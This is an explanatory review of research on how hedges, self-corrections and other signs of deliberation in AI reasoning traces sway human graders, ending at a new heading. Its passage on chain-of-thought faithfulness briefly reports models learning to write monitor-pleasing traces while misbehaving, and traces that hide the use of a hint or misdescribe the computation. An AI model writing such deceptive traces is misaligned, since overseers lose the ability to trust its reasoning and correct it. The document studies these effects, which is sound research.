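# How signs of deliberation in AI reasoning affect human judgements of correctness

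## What graders see and how bias in their ratings is measured

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text often reads like a person thinking aloud. It may contain cautious phrases, numbered steps or remarks such as "wait, let me reconsider". A deliberation marker is any wording like this that suggests careful thought, whether or not any took place. Graders read these markers along with the mathematics or medical advice they are judging, and the markers may influence their ratings.

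A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? The three answers below all contain the same mistake.

- Plain: "To undo a 20% discount, add 20%. 80 × 1.2 = 96. The coat cost £96."
- Hedged: "To undo a 20% discount, I think you add 20%. 80 × 1.2 = 96. The coat probably cost £96."
- With a second look: "To undo a 20% discount, add 20%. 80 × 1.2 = 96. Wait, let me reconsider. Yes, 80 × 1.2 is 96. The coat cost £96."

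All three answers are wrong. The discount came off the original price, so £80 is 80% of that price and the coat cost £100. A grader, meaning a person who judges a model's output, will fail all three if they notice this. But some graders are in a hurry or unsure of percentages, and have to rely partly on how an answer sounds. The hedges might put them off or might seem honest. The second look might reassure them, although it only repeats the multiplication and doesn't recheck the faulty first step.

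### Reasoning traces and the people who grade them

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before giving its answer. Users of earlier models put worked examples in the prompt to get step-by-step output, whereas developers now train "reasoning models" to produce the steps unprompted, according to *ReTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for reading traces. Delimiters separate the trace from the final answer, as *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) explains, and words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often mark changes of direction within the trace.

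How much of a model's reasoning a grader sees depends on the product. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes internal reasoning that precedes the response. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of its Claude models never receive the raw trace, only a summary, and on many models the summary is also off by default. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show their traces, which the programmer Armin Ronacher describes as "long and confusing". Consistent with his description, the 18 participants in the *ReTrace* user study understood traces better, and found the task easier, with an interactive visualisation than with the raw text. Experiments that show people raw traces therefore most closely resemble working with an open-weight model. Most users probably see deliberation markers in a summary or in the answer itself.

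Paid annotators do much of the grading. In a typical setup, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers online for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* and showed them model outputs two at a time. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group answered yes-or-no questions about specific errors. Annotators agreed well on whether a response had refused the request (0.94 on an agreement index with a maximum of 1) and less well on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Checking facts takes more work than spotting a refusal, so annotators who want to save effort have a motive to rely on surface cues.

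Developers use graders' ratings to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Graders see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. These choices form preference data, to which developers fit a reward model, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns paired choices into scores. The reward model scores the quality of a response to a prompt, and developers then train another model to produce responses that score highly. If graders favour a phrase for its sound, the reward model can pick up the same preference, and training can make the other model use the phrase more often.

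Outside the laboratory, users in effect grade an AI's answers when they decide whether to act on them. Access to advice can change that decision even when its wording isn't varied. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 812 participants, access to AI advice made people less likely to withhold judgement and lowered their share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points.

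### Four kinds of deliberation marker

Hedges and boosters change how certain a text sounds. In *Critical or Compliant?*, an experiment on AI explanations of moral judgements, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) produced hedged versions of the explanations with words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", and confident versions with "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt".

Stepwise phrasing presents an answer as a procedure, with words such as "first", "step 2" and "therefore". This phrasing does not show whether the logic is sound, because a writer can number sentences that do not follow from one another or write a sound derivation as a single unnumbered paragraph.

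A trace that reaches £96, goes back to the discount and ends at £100 has corrected itself. A reconsideration cue can open with exactly the same words and change nothing, as in the coat example, so a reader has to look past the phrase to tell which has happened. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) checked for such changes on a large scale, using 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every place where a trace had arrived at a candidate answer, then compared each candidate with the next. Over 90% of the stretches between candidates left the answer as it was, whether it was right or wrong. Stretches that turned a wrong answer into a right one usually made up less than 2%.

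Those figures are for mathematics problems and 2025 models, and they depend on a definition based on the model's answers rather than its wording. If a model writes "wait" and fixes a step before it has reached any answer, the fix isn't counted. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the output, depending on the model, so a grader who sees the raw trace may spend a good part of the time reading confirmation of an answer the model has already reached.

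The word "wait" alone is a poor guide to what a model is doing. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, linked it to restarting, recalling earlier knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of the word by whether they come before or after a jump in the model's probability for its answer. "Rethink" uses come before the jump and usually extend or reopen the reasoning, while "recall" uses come after it, when the model already has the solution and is checking or restating it. Two studies of "reflection" may also measure text that hardly overlaps, because researchers count different things as reflection. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) collects word lists from earlier work, including one of ten "reflective" words, among them "but" and "however", another of 35 markers, and a published dictionary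 that leaves out "wait".

### Same content, different wording

The effect of a marker on a grader is the difference in rating between two versions of a text that share every claim, step and error and differ only in wording. The two versions form a content-matched pair. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write the average of this difference as

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where X is the prompt, Y(1) the response with the feature of interest, Y(0) the same response without it, and R the rating. Their R is the output of a reward model, but the definition works just as well for a human score.

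It is much easier to compare the average ratings of ordinary answers with and without markers, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. In an example from Reber and colleagues, negative reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typing errors, so a score that depends only on typing errors appears to depend on negativity.

The same confusion can arise with deliberation markers, because answers that contain many of them also differ in length, problem difficulty and actual quality. Kang and colleagues found, for instance, that models re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Graders who ignore wording entirely might accept 90% of answers to easy problems and 50% of answers to hard ones. If 80% of the answers with markers come from easy problems, but only 20% of those without, these graders would accept 82% of the answers with markers and 58% of those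 without, a 24-point gap that the markers did not cause.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and ratings of overall quality. This could be because assertive wording made responses seem better, or because good responses seemed more assertive.

Matched pairs are hard to make because changing one feature of a response can change others. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness by giving the models hidden instructions, such as to respond in a cautious and uncertain way. That instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to produce shorter responses, with fewer claims that could be false. The researchers set the refusals aside and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors each version contained. Park and colleagues came closer to an ideal matched pair by swapping individual words inside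 fixed reasoning and checking that the length had not changed. Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text and found that it also fixed typing errors. They therefore have the text rewritten a second time, back to its original style, and compare the two rewrites, so that the accidental changes cancel out if they are equally common in both directions.

The coat example also fails a strict test, because its third version is longer than the plain one. A fair comparison would add a neutral sentence to the plain version to make the lengths equal. Hedges are harder to test because they change the claim. "Probably £96" is weaker than "£96", so a grader who treats the two differently may be reading carefully. Exact matching is impossible when a self-correction changes something, because removing the correction also removes content, either the wrong first attempt or the repair.

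### Four outcomes that studies often mix

Judged correctness is whether a grader marks the coat answer right or wrong. Preference is whether they choose it over a rival answer, and they might prefer it to a worse one without believing it. Stated trust is how much they say they would rely on the system. Error detection is whether they notice a faulty step.

An overall quality score is a weak proxy for a judgement of correctness. When Hosking and colleagues modelled quality scores from the errors that annotators had marked, refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

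Park and colleagues measured several outcomes in the same people. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgement. Some explanations had no errors, and others contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82, and both tended to be lower among people who reported an error. Tone affected only the error reports: 40.5% of participants reported an error when the wording was confident, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral. Measuring trust alone would have missed this effect, because average trust was 2.70 in both conditions.

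However, the averages by tone appear to combine sound and flawed explanations, since participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones alone. The drop in error reports therefore has two possible causes. Confident wording may have made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, or it may have made them less likely to report errors in any reasoning, including sound reasoning.

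### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Psychologists first applied it to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who check AI outputs. Applied to grading, the theory assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of correctness. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from correct and incorrect answers overlap. The grader accepts an answer when its impression exceeds some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups of impressions, and acceptance bias is the grader's general readiness to say "correct", which depends on where the threshold lies.

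Both follow from two observed shares. H is the share of correct answers that graders accept, and F is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′ rises as they get better at it. The value of c is negative when graders are biased towards accepting answers and positive when they are biased towards rejecting them.

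Suppose, as an invented example, that graders judge a set of answers without deliberation markers and a matched set with them.

| | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without markers | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| With markers | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |

With the markers, the graders tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they accept more of both, including 12 more of every 100 wrong answers. If the markers had raised H to 80% and left F at 40%, d′ would have risen to about 1.09, and the markers would have helped the graders tell right answers from wrong ones.

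Accuracy alone would hide this bias. If 80% of the answers in the set are correct, the graders' verdicts are right 68% of the time without markers and about 74% with them, so the markers seem to help. If only 20% are correct, the same graders' accuracy falls from 62% without markers to about 54% with them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two imaginary participants in a memory test who have the same d′ of 2.0 but score 84% and 74% correct, only because the second says "yes" more readily.

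Participants in the study by Park and colleagues accepted 84.5% of the clean explanations, 60.6% of those with an omission and 31.0% of those with a contradiction. Putting these shares into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.75 for omissions and 1.5 for contradictions, so the invented graders above are about as good as real people looking for a missing step.

People can also be biased towards rejecting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to ten datasets of decisions made with AI advice, on matters ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted 34% of correct advice and rejected 80% of wrong advice, which corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. People are reluctant to give up an answer they have already settled on, but this reluctance doesn't apply to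 a grader who starts from the model's answer.

This method requires graders to see both correct and wrong answers, a requirement that Wixted says researchers still overlook surprisingly often. A share of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers commonly add half a case to each count of acceptances and one to each total. The formulas also assume that graders' impressions of correct answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, d′ can shift when only the bias has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. A lower c could mean that the markers make every answer seem a little more right or that they make the grader less demanding, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

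Preferences need different treatment because a grader who must choose one of two responses has no threshold for acceptance. When one response is correct and the other is wrong, the share of correct choices measures discrimination directly, provided that the grader isn't already biased towards either response. A bias towards deliberation markers raises that share if the markers appear mostly in correct responses and lowers it if they appear mostly in wrong ones, so an experimenter has to put them in correct and wrong responses equally often.

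## Whether hedges and self-corrections predict a correct answer

An experimenter can put deliberation markers in correct and wrong answers equally often, but models may not produce them equally often in both. If a marker appears mostly in wrong answers, a grader can reasonably score answers lower for containing it.

### What an ideal grader would do

Suppose that a grader cannot check the working at all. Bayes' rule then gives the right adjustment:

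odds after seeing the marker = odds before × (share of correct answers with the marker ÷ share of wrong answers with the marker),

where the odds are those of the answer being correct. If the marker is equally common in both groups, the fraction is 1 and the grader should ignore it. If it is twice as common in wrong answers, the grader should halve the odds. Graders misuse a marker when they adjust by more or less than this, so ignoring a useful marker is also a mistake.

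A grader who can check the working has less need for hedges and self-corrections as clues to whether an answer is correct. Once they have spotted the mistake in the coat answer, a "probably" before the £96 gives them no further help in judging it.

In experiments with content-matched pairs, the researcher adds or removes hedges and self-corrections, so they carry no information about correctness. Graders who don't know this may still react to them out of a habit that works well on ordinary answers. A difference in ratings within a pair shows that wording influences graders. To judge whether they rely on it too much, we also need to know how well the same wording predicts correctness in ordinary model output.

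### Traces without hedges

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, measured whether hedges predict a correct answer. They collected 5,455 reasoning traces from seven models answering multiple-choice questions that took several steps to solve. Four models supplied full traces and three supplied summaries. The researchers built a list of hedges for each model, starting from words such as "maybe", "probably" and "seems", and searched the traces for them. They found no hedges in 25.4% of the traces, and 96.1% of those traces ended in a correct answer.

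Another result in the paper implies that about 80.5% of answers were correct, which means roughly 75% of the answers with hedged traces were correct. On these figures, about 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones had no hedges in their traces. The absence of hedges therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about six, while the presence of a hedge multiplies them by about 0.7. A grader who accepted only the unhedged answers would be right 43% of the time, compared with about 80.5% for one who accepted every answer.

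Pandey and colleagues' figures pool models that hedge at very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53.3% of its traces, compared with 4.3% for the small model Qwen3 4B and 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the pooled difference may therefore reflect which model produced the answer. Summaries lacked hedges twice as often as full traces (35.4% against 17.7%), which Pandey and colleagues attribute to compression. A reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether the full trace had no hedges or the summary left them out.

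A second measure avoids the problem of pooling. The researchers divided the number of hedges in each trace by one plus the number of checking words, such as "recheck" and "verifying". They then compared correct and wrong traces from the same model on the same set of questions. The correct trace had the lower ratio in about 75% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong trace. Trace length alone identifies the correct trace in about 70% of pairs, and guessing would do so in 50%. Because the ratio combines hedges with checking words, it doesn't isolate the effect of the checking words. The paper also warns that a model could distort the ratio by writing checking words without checking anything.

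One annotator reviewed the 54 unhedged answers that the answer keys marked wrong and judged that only eight were real mistakes. The others had faulty keys, formatting mismatches or ambiguous questions. Counting those as correct would raise the accuracy of unhedged traces to 99.4%, but nobody reviewed the hedged traces this way, so only the uncorrected figures allow a fair comparison.

### Second looks and changes of approach

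Phrases that signal a change of strategy, such as "let me try another" and "dead end", seem to be an even stronger sign of a wrong answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that such phrases were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. They include "alternatively", which on its own shows the same ratio in traces from Nemotron, Nvidia's family of reasoning models.

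These are counts per trace, however, and wrong traces tend to be longer. In 960 attempts by a small Nemotron model at 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy fell steadily as traces grew longer. Sorting the traces into five groups by length and counting phrases per 100 words removed most of the difference in wording. Cues such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider" appeared about once every 200 words in both correct and incorrect traces, and changes of strategy were rare in both. A grader who has already noticed that a trace is very long therefore learns little from counting how often "wait" appears.

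Repeated calculation distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones better. In the shortest fifth of traces, incorrect ones contained 14.6 repeated calculations per 100 words, compared with 4.9 in correct ones. A model can repeat a calculation without using any phrase that suggests careful thought.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed published traces from six open-weight reasoning models, comparing correct with incorrect traces after adjusting for trace length, model and problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, incorrect traces contained 0.43 more cues such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" per 1,000 characters (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69), or about four more in a trace of 10,000 characters. On Cortes, a test of reasoning about relations, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out no difference. Each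 model had made only five to eight errors on that test.

Wang classifies these cues as "hedging", as do Lee and colleagues, although most of the cues introduce a second check and do not weaken a claim. These results therefore don't replicate or contradict the finding about words like "maybe".

Wang also counted explicit retractions, such as "scratch that" and "ignore that", and found no significant difference on either task. The estimated gap on the grid puzzles was about one per 550,000 characters, which suggests that the models hardly ever wrote them. The test is therefore weak evidence about self-correction in general.

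Length can mislead graders who judge models by human standards. When people attempted the same grid puzzle, their successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. This contrast doesn't hold for every task. When Wang analysed people and models separately on Cortes, successful attempts were longer for both.

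### Difficulty as a common cause

Problem difficulty may explain much of the link between errors and hedges or self-corrections. Models hesitate more and make more mistakes on hard problems, so hesitation and mistakes would occur together even if hesitating did no harm. In that case, deleting the hesitant words would not improve the answers.

Difficulty can also flatter a marker: Kang and colleagues saw more rechecking on easy problems, which models are likely to get right anyway.

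How useful hedges and self-corrections are to a grader depends on the task. Someone who grades single answers to questions of unknown difficulty can reasonably treat them as a sign that the question was hard. They are less useful to a specialist who already knows how hard the question was. When graders choose between two responses to the same prompt, as they do for preference data, the difficulty is the same for both, so hedges and self-corrections help only if they distinguish good attempts at that problem from bad ones.

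Wang's adjusted figures come closest to this last case, but each model attempted each problem only once. The figures therefore compare different models, and a problem that is hard for one may be easy for another. A better test would compare one model's successful and failed attempts at the same problem, over many attempts. Lee and colleagues had 32 attempts at each problem, but grouped them by length.

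### Corrections that repair an answer

A model may hesitate because it has made a mistake, and rechecking may correct the answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recover from mistakes planted in their work. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, for instance by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

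In one problem, an employee earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with "However", cited the problem's figure of 1.2, and recalculated. The table shows how often each model still reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | No planted error | Error planted in the model's own opening |
|---|---|---|
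| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

The first two are reasoning models, and they recovered most often. But QwQ recovered only 24.0% of the time when a different model had written the opening. The researchers read its answers and found that whether QwQ used its usual self-questioning style depended on the style of the text it was continuing. This suggests that, at least for QwQ, the self-questioning style and the ability to correct mistakes are linked.

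The planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones, since many of them contradicted the problem statement. Silver and colleagues also saw models correct errors without announcing it, so a high recovery rate doesn't mean that the models signalled reconsideration before each correction.

Other work confirms that a model can change its answer without any cue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a trace that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines Huginn, a model that reasons through repeated internal passes and writes no steps. The study measured the probability of each of four answers after every pass. It found that the model abandoned a leading answer in 32% of cases, and that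 this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%.

A useful correction is hard to identify from wording alone. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a change of strategy as an "Aha!" moment only if earlier versions of the model consistently failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and if traces with the change are correct more often than traces overall. A grader who has only one trace can't check any of these conditions, but can still check whether the step after "wait" fixes anything.

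### Where the markers come from

Models can learn to write "wait" from training that rewards only correct final answers, even if human graders never favoured the word. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of this training, in which a model writes a trace and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known solution. Two traces that end in the same answer earn the same reward for correctness, however different their wording.

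A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r is the reward for one attempt and A is the strength with which training reinforces it. Suppose that four of 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then A is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The algorithm applies that number to every token in the attempt. If second looks help the model reach correct answers, training makes them more frequent. But a "wait" that leads nowhere gets the same +1.73 if the answer happens to be right.

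No human has to approve the prose during this process. Silver and colleagues cite R1-Zero, which learned to write self-evaluating text when the company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. Their own results suggest that the training amplifies an existing behaviour, since models without special training for reasoning also wrote "Wait" and "Hold on" when they corrected planted errors. Developers can pass the style on by training smaller models on the reasoning traces of larger ones.

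Human preferences may still shape the wording at other stages, but outcome-based training is enough to explain why the markers exist. It also gives some reason to expect them to be informative, because merely sounding careful earns no reward when only the answer is scored. That reason could weaken once the reward depends on the text. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for traces that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such traces while still misbehaving.

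A change in training can alter what a marker indicates, even if the training doesn't reward wording. Lee and colleagues tried a method that rewards the parts of a trace that lead to a correct intermediate answer and penalises those that lead away from one. Compared with a standard method, phrases announcing a change of strategy fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while phrases pointing out a contradiction, such as "can't be right", rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1% to 59.4%, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model was finding and fixing more of its errors. On one of the four sets, though, phrases pointing out a contradiction became more common while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Graders who learn what a phrase tends to indicate in one model may therefore misjudge it in another.

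### Whether a trace describes the computation

A hedge or self-correction can predict an error without describing what the model did. Graders may still read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, and trust the answer because the account makes sense.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning trace affect later parts. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later "target" sentence. They used no random sampling, so any change in the target came from the deletion. If the target's meaning changed substantially, it depended on the deleted sentence.

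The researchers turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each offered four earlier sentences, only one of which affected the target, and included a hint of what the model would have written without that sentence. The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

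One question concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have started its next sentence differently. Another option restated the numbers in the problem, which were still in the original question. A reader could easily dismiss the correct choice as filler and think the restated numbers were more important.

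Accuracy was 37.8% for the DeepSeek-R1 traces and 20.9% for the Qwen3 traces. The second figure is below chance, so people may have picked sentences that mattered to the argument but not to the next piece of text. Both models had solved every problem correctly and nobody had to look for a mistake, so these results don't show that people are bad at judging answers. A reader can check that a derivation is valid without knowing which sentences influenced the model.

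The experiment is part of a wider dispute about whether traces reflect what models compute. Barez and colleagues argue that they often don't, and that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without further tests. In one experiment they describe, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored approximations, but described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

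Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain in *State over Tokens* how the text a model writes can help it reach an answer without showing how it got there. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The words let the person continue the work, but much of the thinking is never written down, and the person may give the words a private meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" could in principle be a code for something unrelated to reconsidering, but they don't demonstrate this for that phrase.

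The best evidence that signs of reconsideration are informative comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which answer the model was leaning towards as it wrote. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it, which means much of the reasoning was for show. On harder questions, the models' leanings developed as they wrote. Backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probes detected a large shift in the leaning. The researchers conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty.

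This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that models rarely changed their answers, because a model can come to favour a different answer before it writes any answer down.

Barez and colleagues also describe an argument against their own view. A model may be able to answer a simple question without writing anything, but it needs written steps to answer a hard one, so the text is part of the computation. If so, traces should be most informative on the hardest problems, which graders also find hardest to check. Training may strengthen the connection between the trace and the answer too. Yu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers that became less likely when they shuffled the steps of the trace. When a hint changed the trained model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative method.

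Even when a hedge reflects real uncertainty, it is a poor guide to whether the final answer is right, because a model can doubt a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Lee and colleagues describe two competition problems on which a model reached the correct answer more than once, kept going with phrases such as "Wait, let me verify", and ran out of space before giving a final answer.

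## Why people take visible effort as a sign of competence

Hedges and self-corrections are at best a rough guide to whether an answer is right, but they may still affect a grader's rating. Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that could explain this, some of which would raise the rating and others lower it. For example, a grader who believes that good thinkers take their time might rate an answer higher for including "Wait, let me reconsider", while one who looks for confidence might rate it lower.

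### The belief that slow thinking is better

De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, ran 11 studies of how people judge fast and slow thinkers, with about 3,000 participants in total, and two more that tested language models. Participants read short descriptions of individuals facing complex reasoning tasks. Some individuals followed their intuition and used little time or effort, while others reflected deeply and used a lot of both. Each description either included the person's accuracy, which was very high or very low, or omitted it.

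Participants saw all six combinations of style and accuracy. In most of the studies, they rated each person from 0 to 10 on how good the person was at reasoning, how smart the person was, and how far they would follow the person's advice. The three ratings were so closely correlated (0.79 to 0.87 in the first study) that the researchers averaged them.

Accuracy had the largest effect, but participants rated the slow thinker above the fast one at every level of accuracy. In the first study, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 1.58 standard deviations, and the preference was strongest when the description did not mention accuracy.

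A phrase like "very high" lets readers imagine that the slow thinker was more accurate, so the third study gave exact scores of 95% for both accurate thinkers and 5% for both inaccurate ones. Participants still preferred the slow thinkers. The preference also held when the researchers made intuition sound efficient by writing that the fast thinker did "not need to" spend much time, and among French participants in France and Indian participants in India. The smallest gap in these follow-up studies was 0.26 standard deviations. *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, a conference poster by Raoelison and De Neys (2026), reports that people who are themselves intuitive thinkers share the preference, although its 241 participants may come from one of the same studies.

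Preferring the slow thinker may be reasonable, because two people with the same score can differ in other ways that bear on how smart they are, and careful thinking might hold up better on a new problem. De Neys and Raoelison came closer to measuring beliefs about correctness with a betting task at the end of their second study. They offered participants £1 for picking someone who would go on to solve a reasoning problem. The accurate slow thinker received 76.8% of the bets and the accurate fast thinker 21.6%. Even among participants who had just ranked the accurate fast thinker as more intelligent, only 46.4% bet on that person. (The contest was fictitious, and everyone received the £1.) However, the descriptions in this study gave no accuracy percentages, so some participants may have bet on the slow thinker because they assumed that person had a better record.

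The preference might be a snap judgement that people correct once they have time to think. The researchers tested this in four further studies. In two, one group had to rate each description within 12 seconds, or within 6 when there was only one question, while another group had to wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. In the other two, participants rated each description against a deadline while remembering a pattern of crosses, then rated it again with no deadline or memory task.

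People preferred the slow thinker in every condition. In the hardest version, they had a 5.5-second deadline and had to remember five crosses in a 4 × 4 grid. When the descriptions in that version gave no accuracy information, the preference was 1.89 points under this pressure and 2.80 points afterwards, so time to think strengthened it. Giving graders more time may therefore not remove this kind of bias unless they use the time to check the answer.

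Language models gave similar ratings. De Neys and Raoelison presented the descriptions 240 times each to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, and both models rated slow thinkers higher. Across the conditions, ChatGPT 4's average ratings differed from people's by 0.44 points, and those of the older ChatGPT 3.5 by 0.62. Both models are old, and repeated runs of one model are not independent opinions. The result is still a reason to check for the same preference in model judges, the language models that developers use in place of human graders.

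Participants were told that someone had reflected deeply, but they saw none of the reasoning. A grader has to infer deep reflection from words such as "let me reconsider", and may not believe that a machine has done it. Participants also rated a thinker, whereas a grader rates one answer. Because the preference weakened when participants knew the thinker's accuracy, it should affect graders most when they can't check the answer.

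The type of question probably matters too. De Neys and Raoelison doubt that people would favour a slow thinker on a sum like 5 + 5, where needing to deliberate could suggest a lack of ability. Rechecking might therefore count against a model on easy questions, which is where models tend to recheck most. In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) found that people favour intuition for personal choices when authenticity matters.

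### Waiting time read as thought

Reasoning models often keep users waiting, and users may take the wait as a sign of thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied the wait without showing any reasoning. Each of 240 participants used a chatbot to complete three tasks. Some had creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others had advisory ones, such as improving a draft reply to a friend. The chatbot's first word appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest of the response followed at a fixed speed. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label.

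Participants then rated the chatbot's responses on scales from 1 to 7.

| Wait | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | no significant difference from either group |

The longer waits raised ratings of thoughtfulness by about a third of a point, but had no significant effect on ratings of trust or clarity, or on whether people thought the chatbot had understood the task. The tasks had no single right answer, so the experiment did not directly test judgements of correctness.

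Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 wrote that the delay made little or no difference. Others suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits. The same model generated every response live, so the groups did not read identical texts. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study of image generators that comes closer to a matched comparison. Its participants often took longer waits to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes gave higher ratings to identical output.

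Tan and colleagues connect their result to the effort heuristic, a tendency to judge the quality of a piece of work by the effort that seems to have gone into it. The evidence for this tendency is mixed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat two of the original 2004 experiments. The second experiment's result replicated but the first's did not, and a revised version of the first then produced mixed results.

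Tan and colleagues also cite research in which well-framed delays made people better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. That improvement would raise d′, the measure of discrimination, whereas a user who simply takes the wait as a mark of quality will accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. Few people in the latency experiment seem to have used the wait to think. Only five, all in the 9-second groups, described using it productively, for example to plan their next question.

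Waiting time can influence people who use a chatbot live. It matters much less for annotators who compare two finished responses, because they don't wait for either one.

### Explanations with little content

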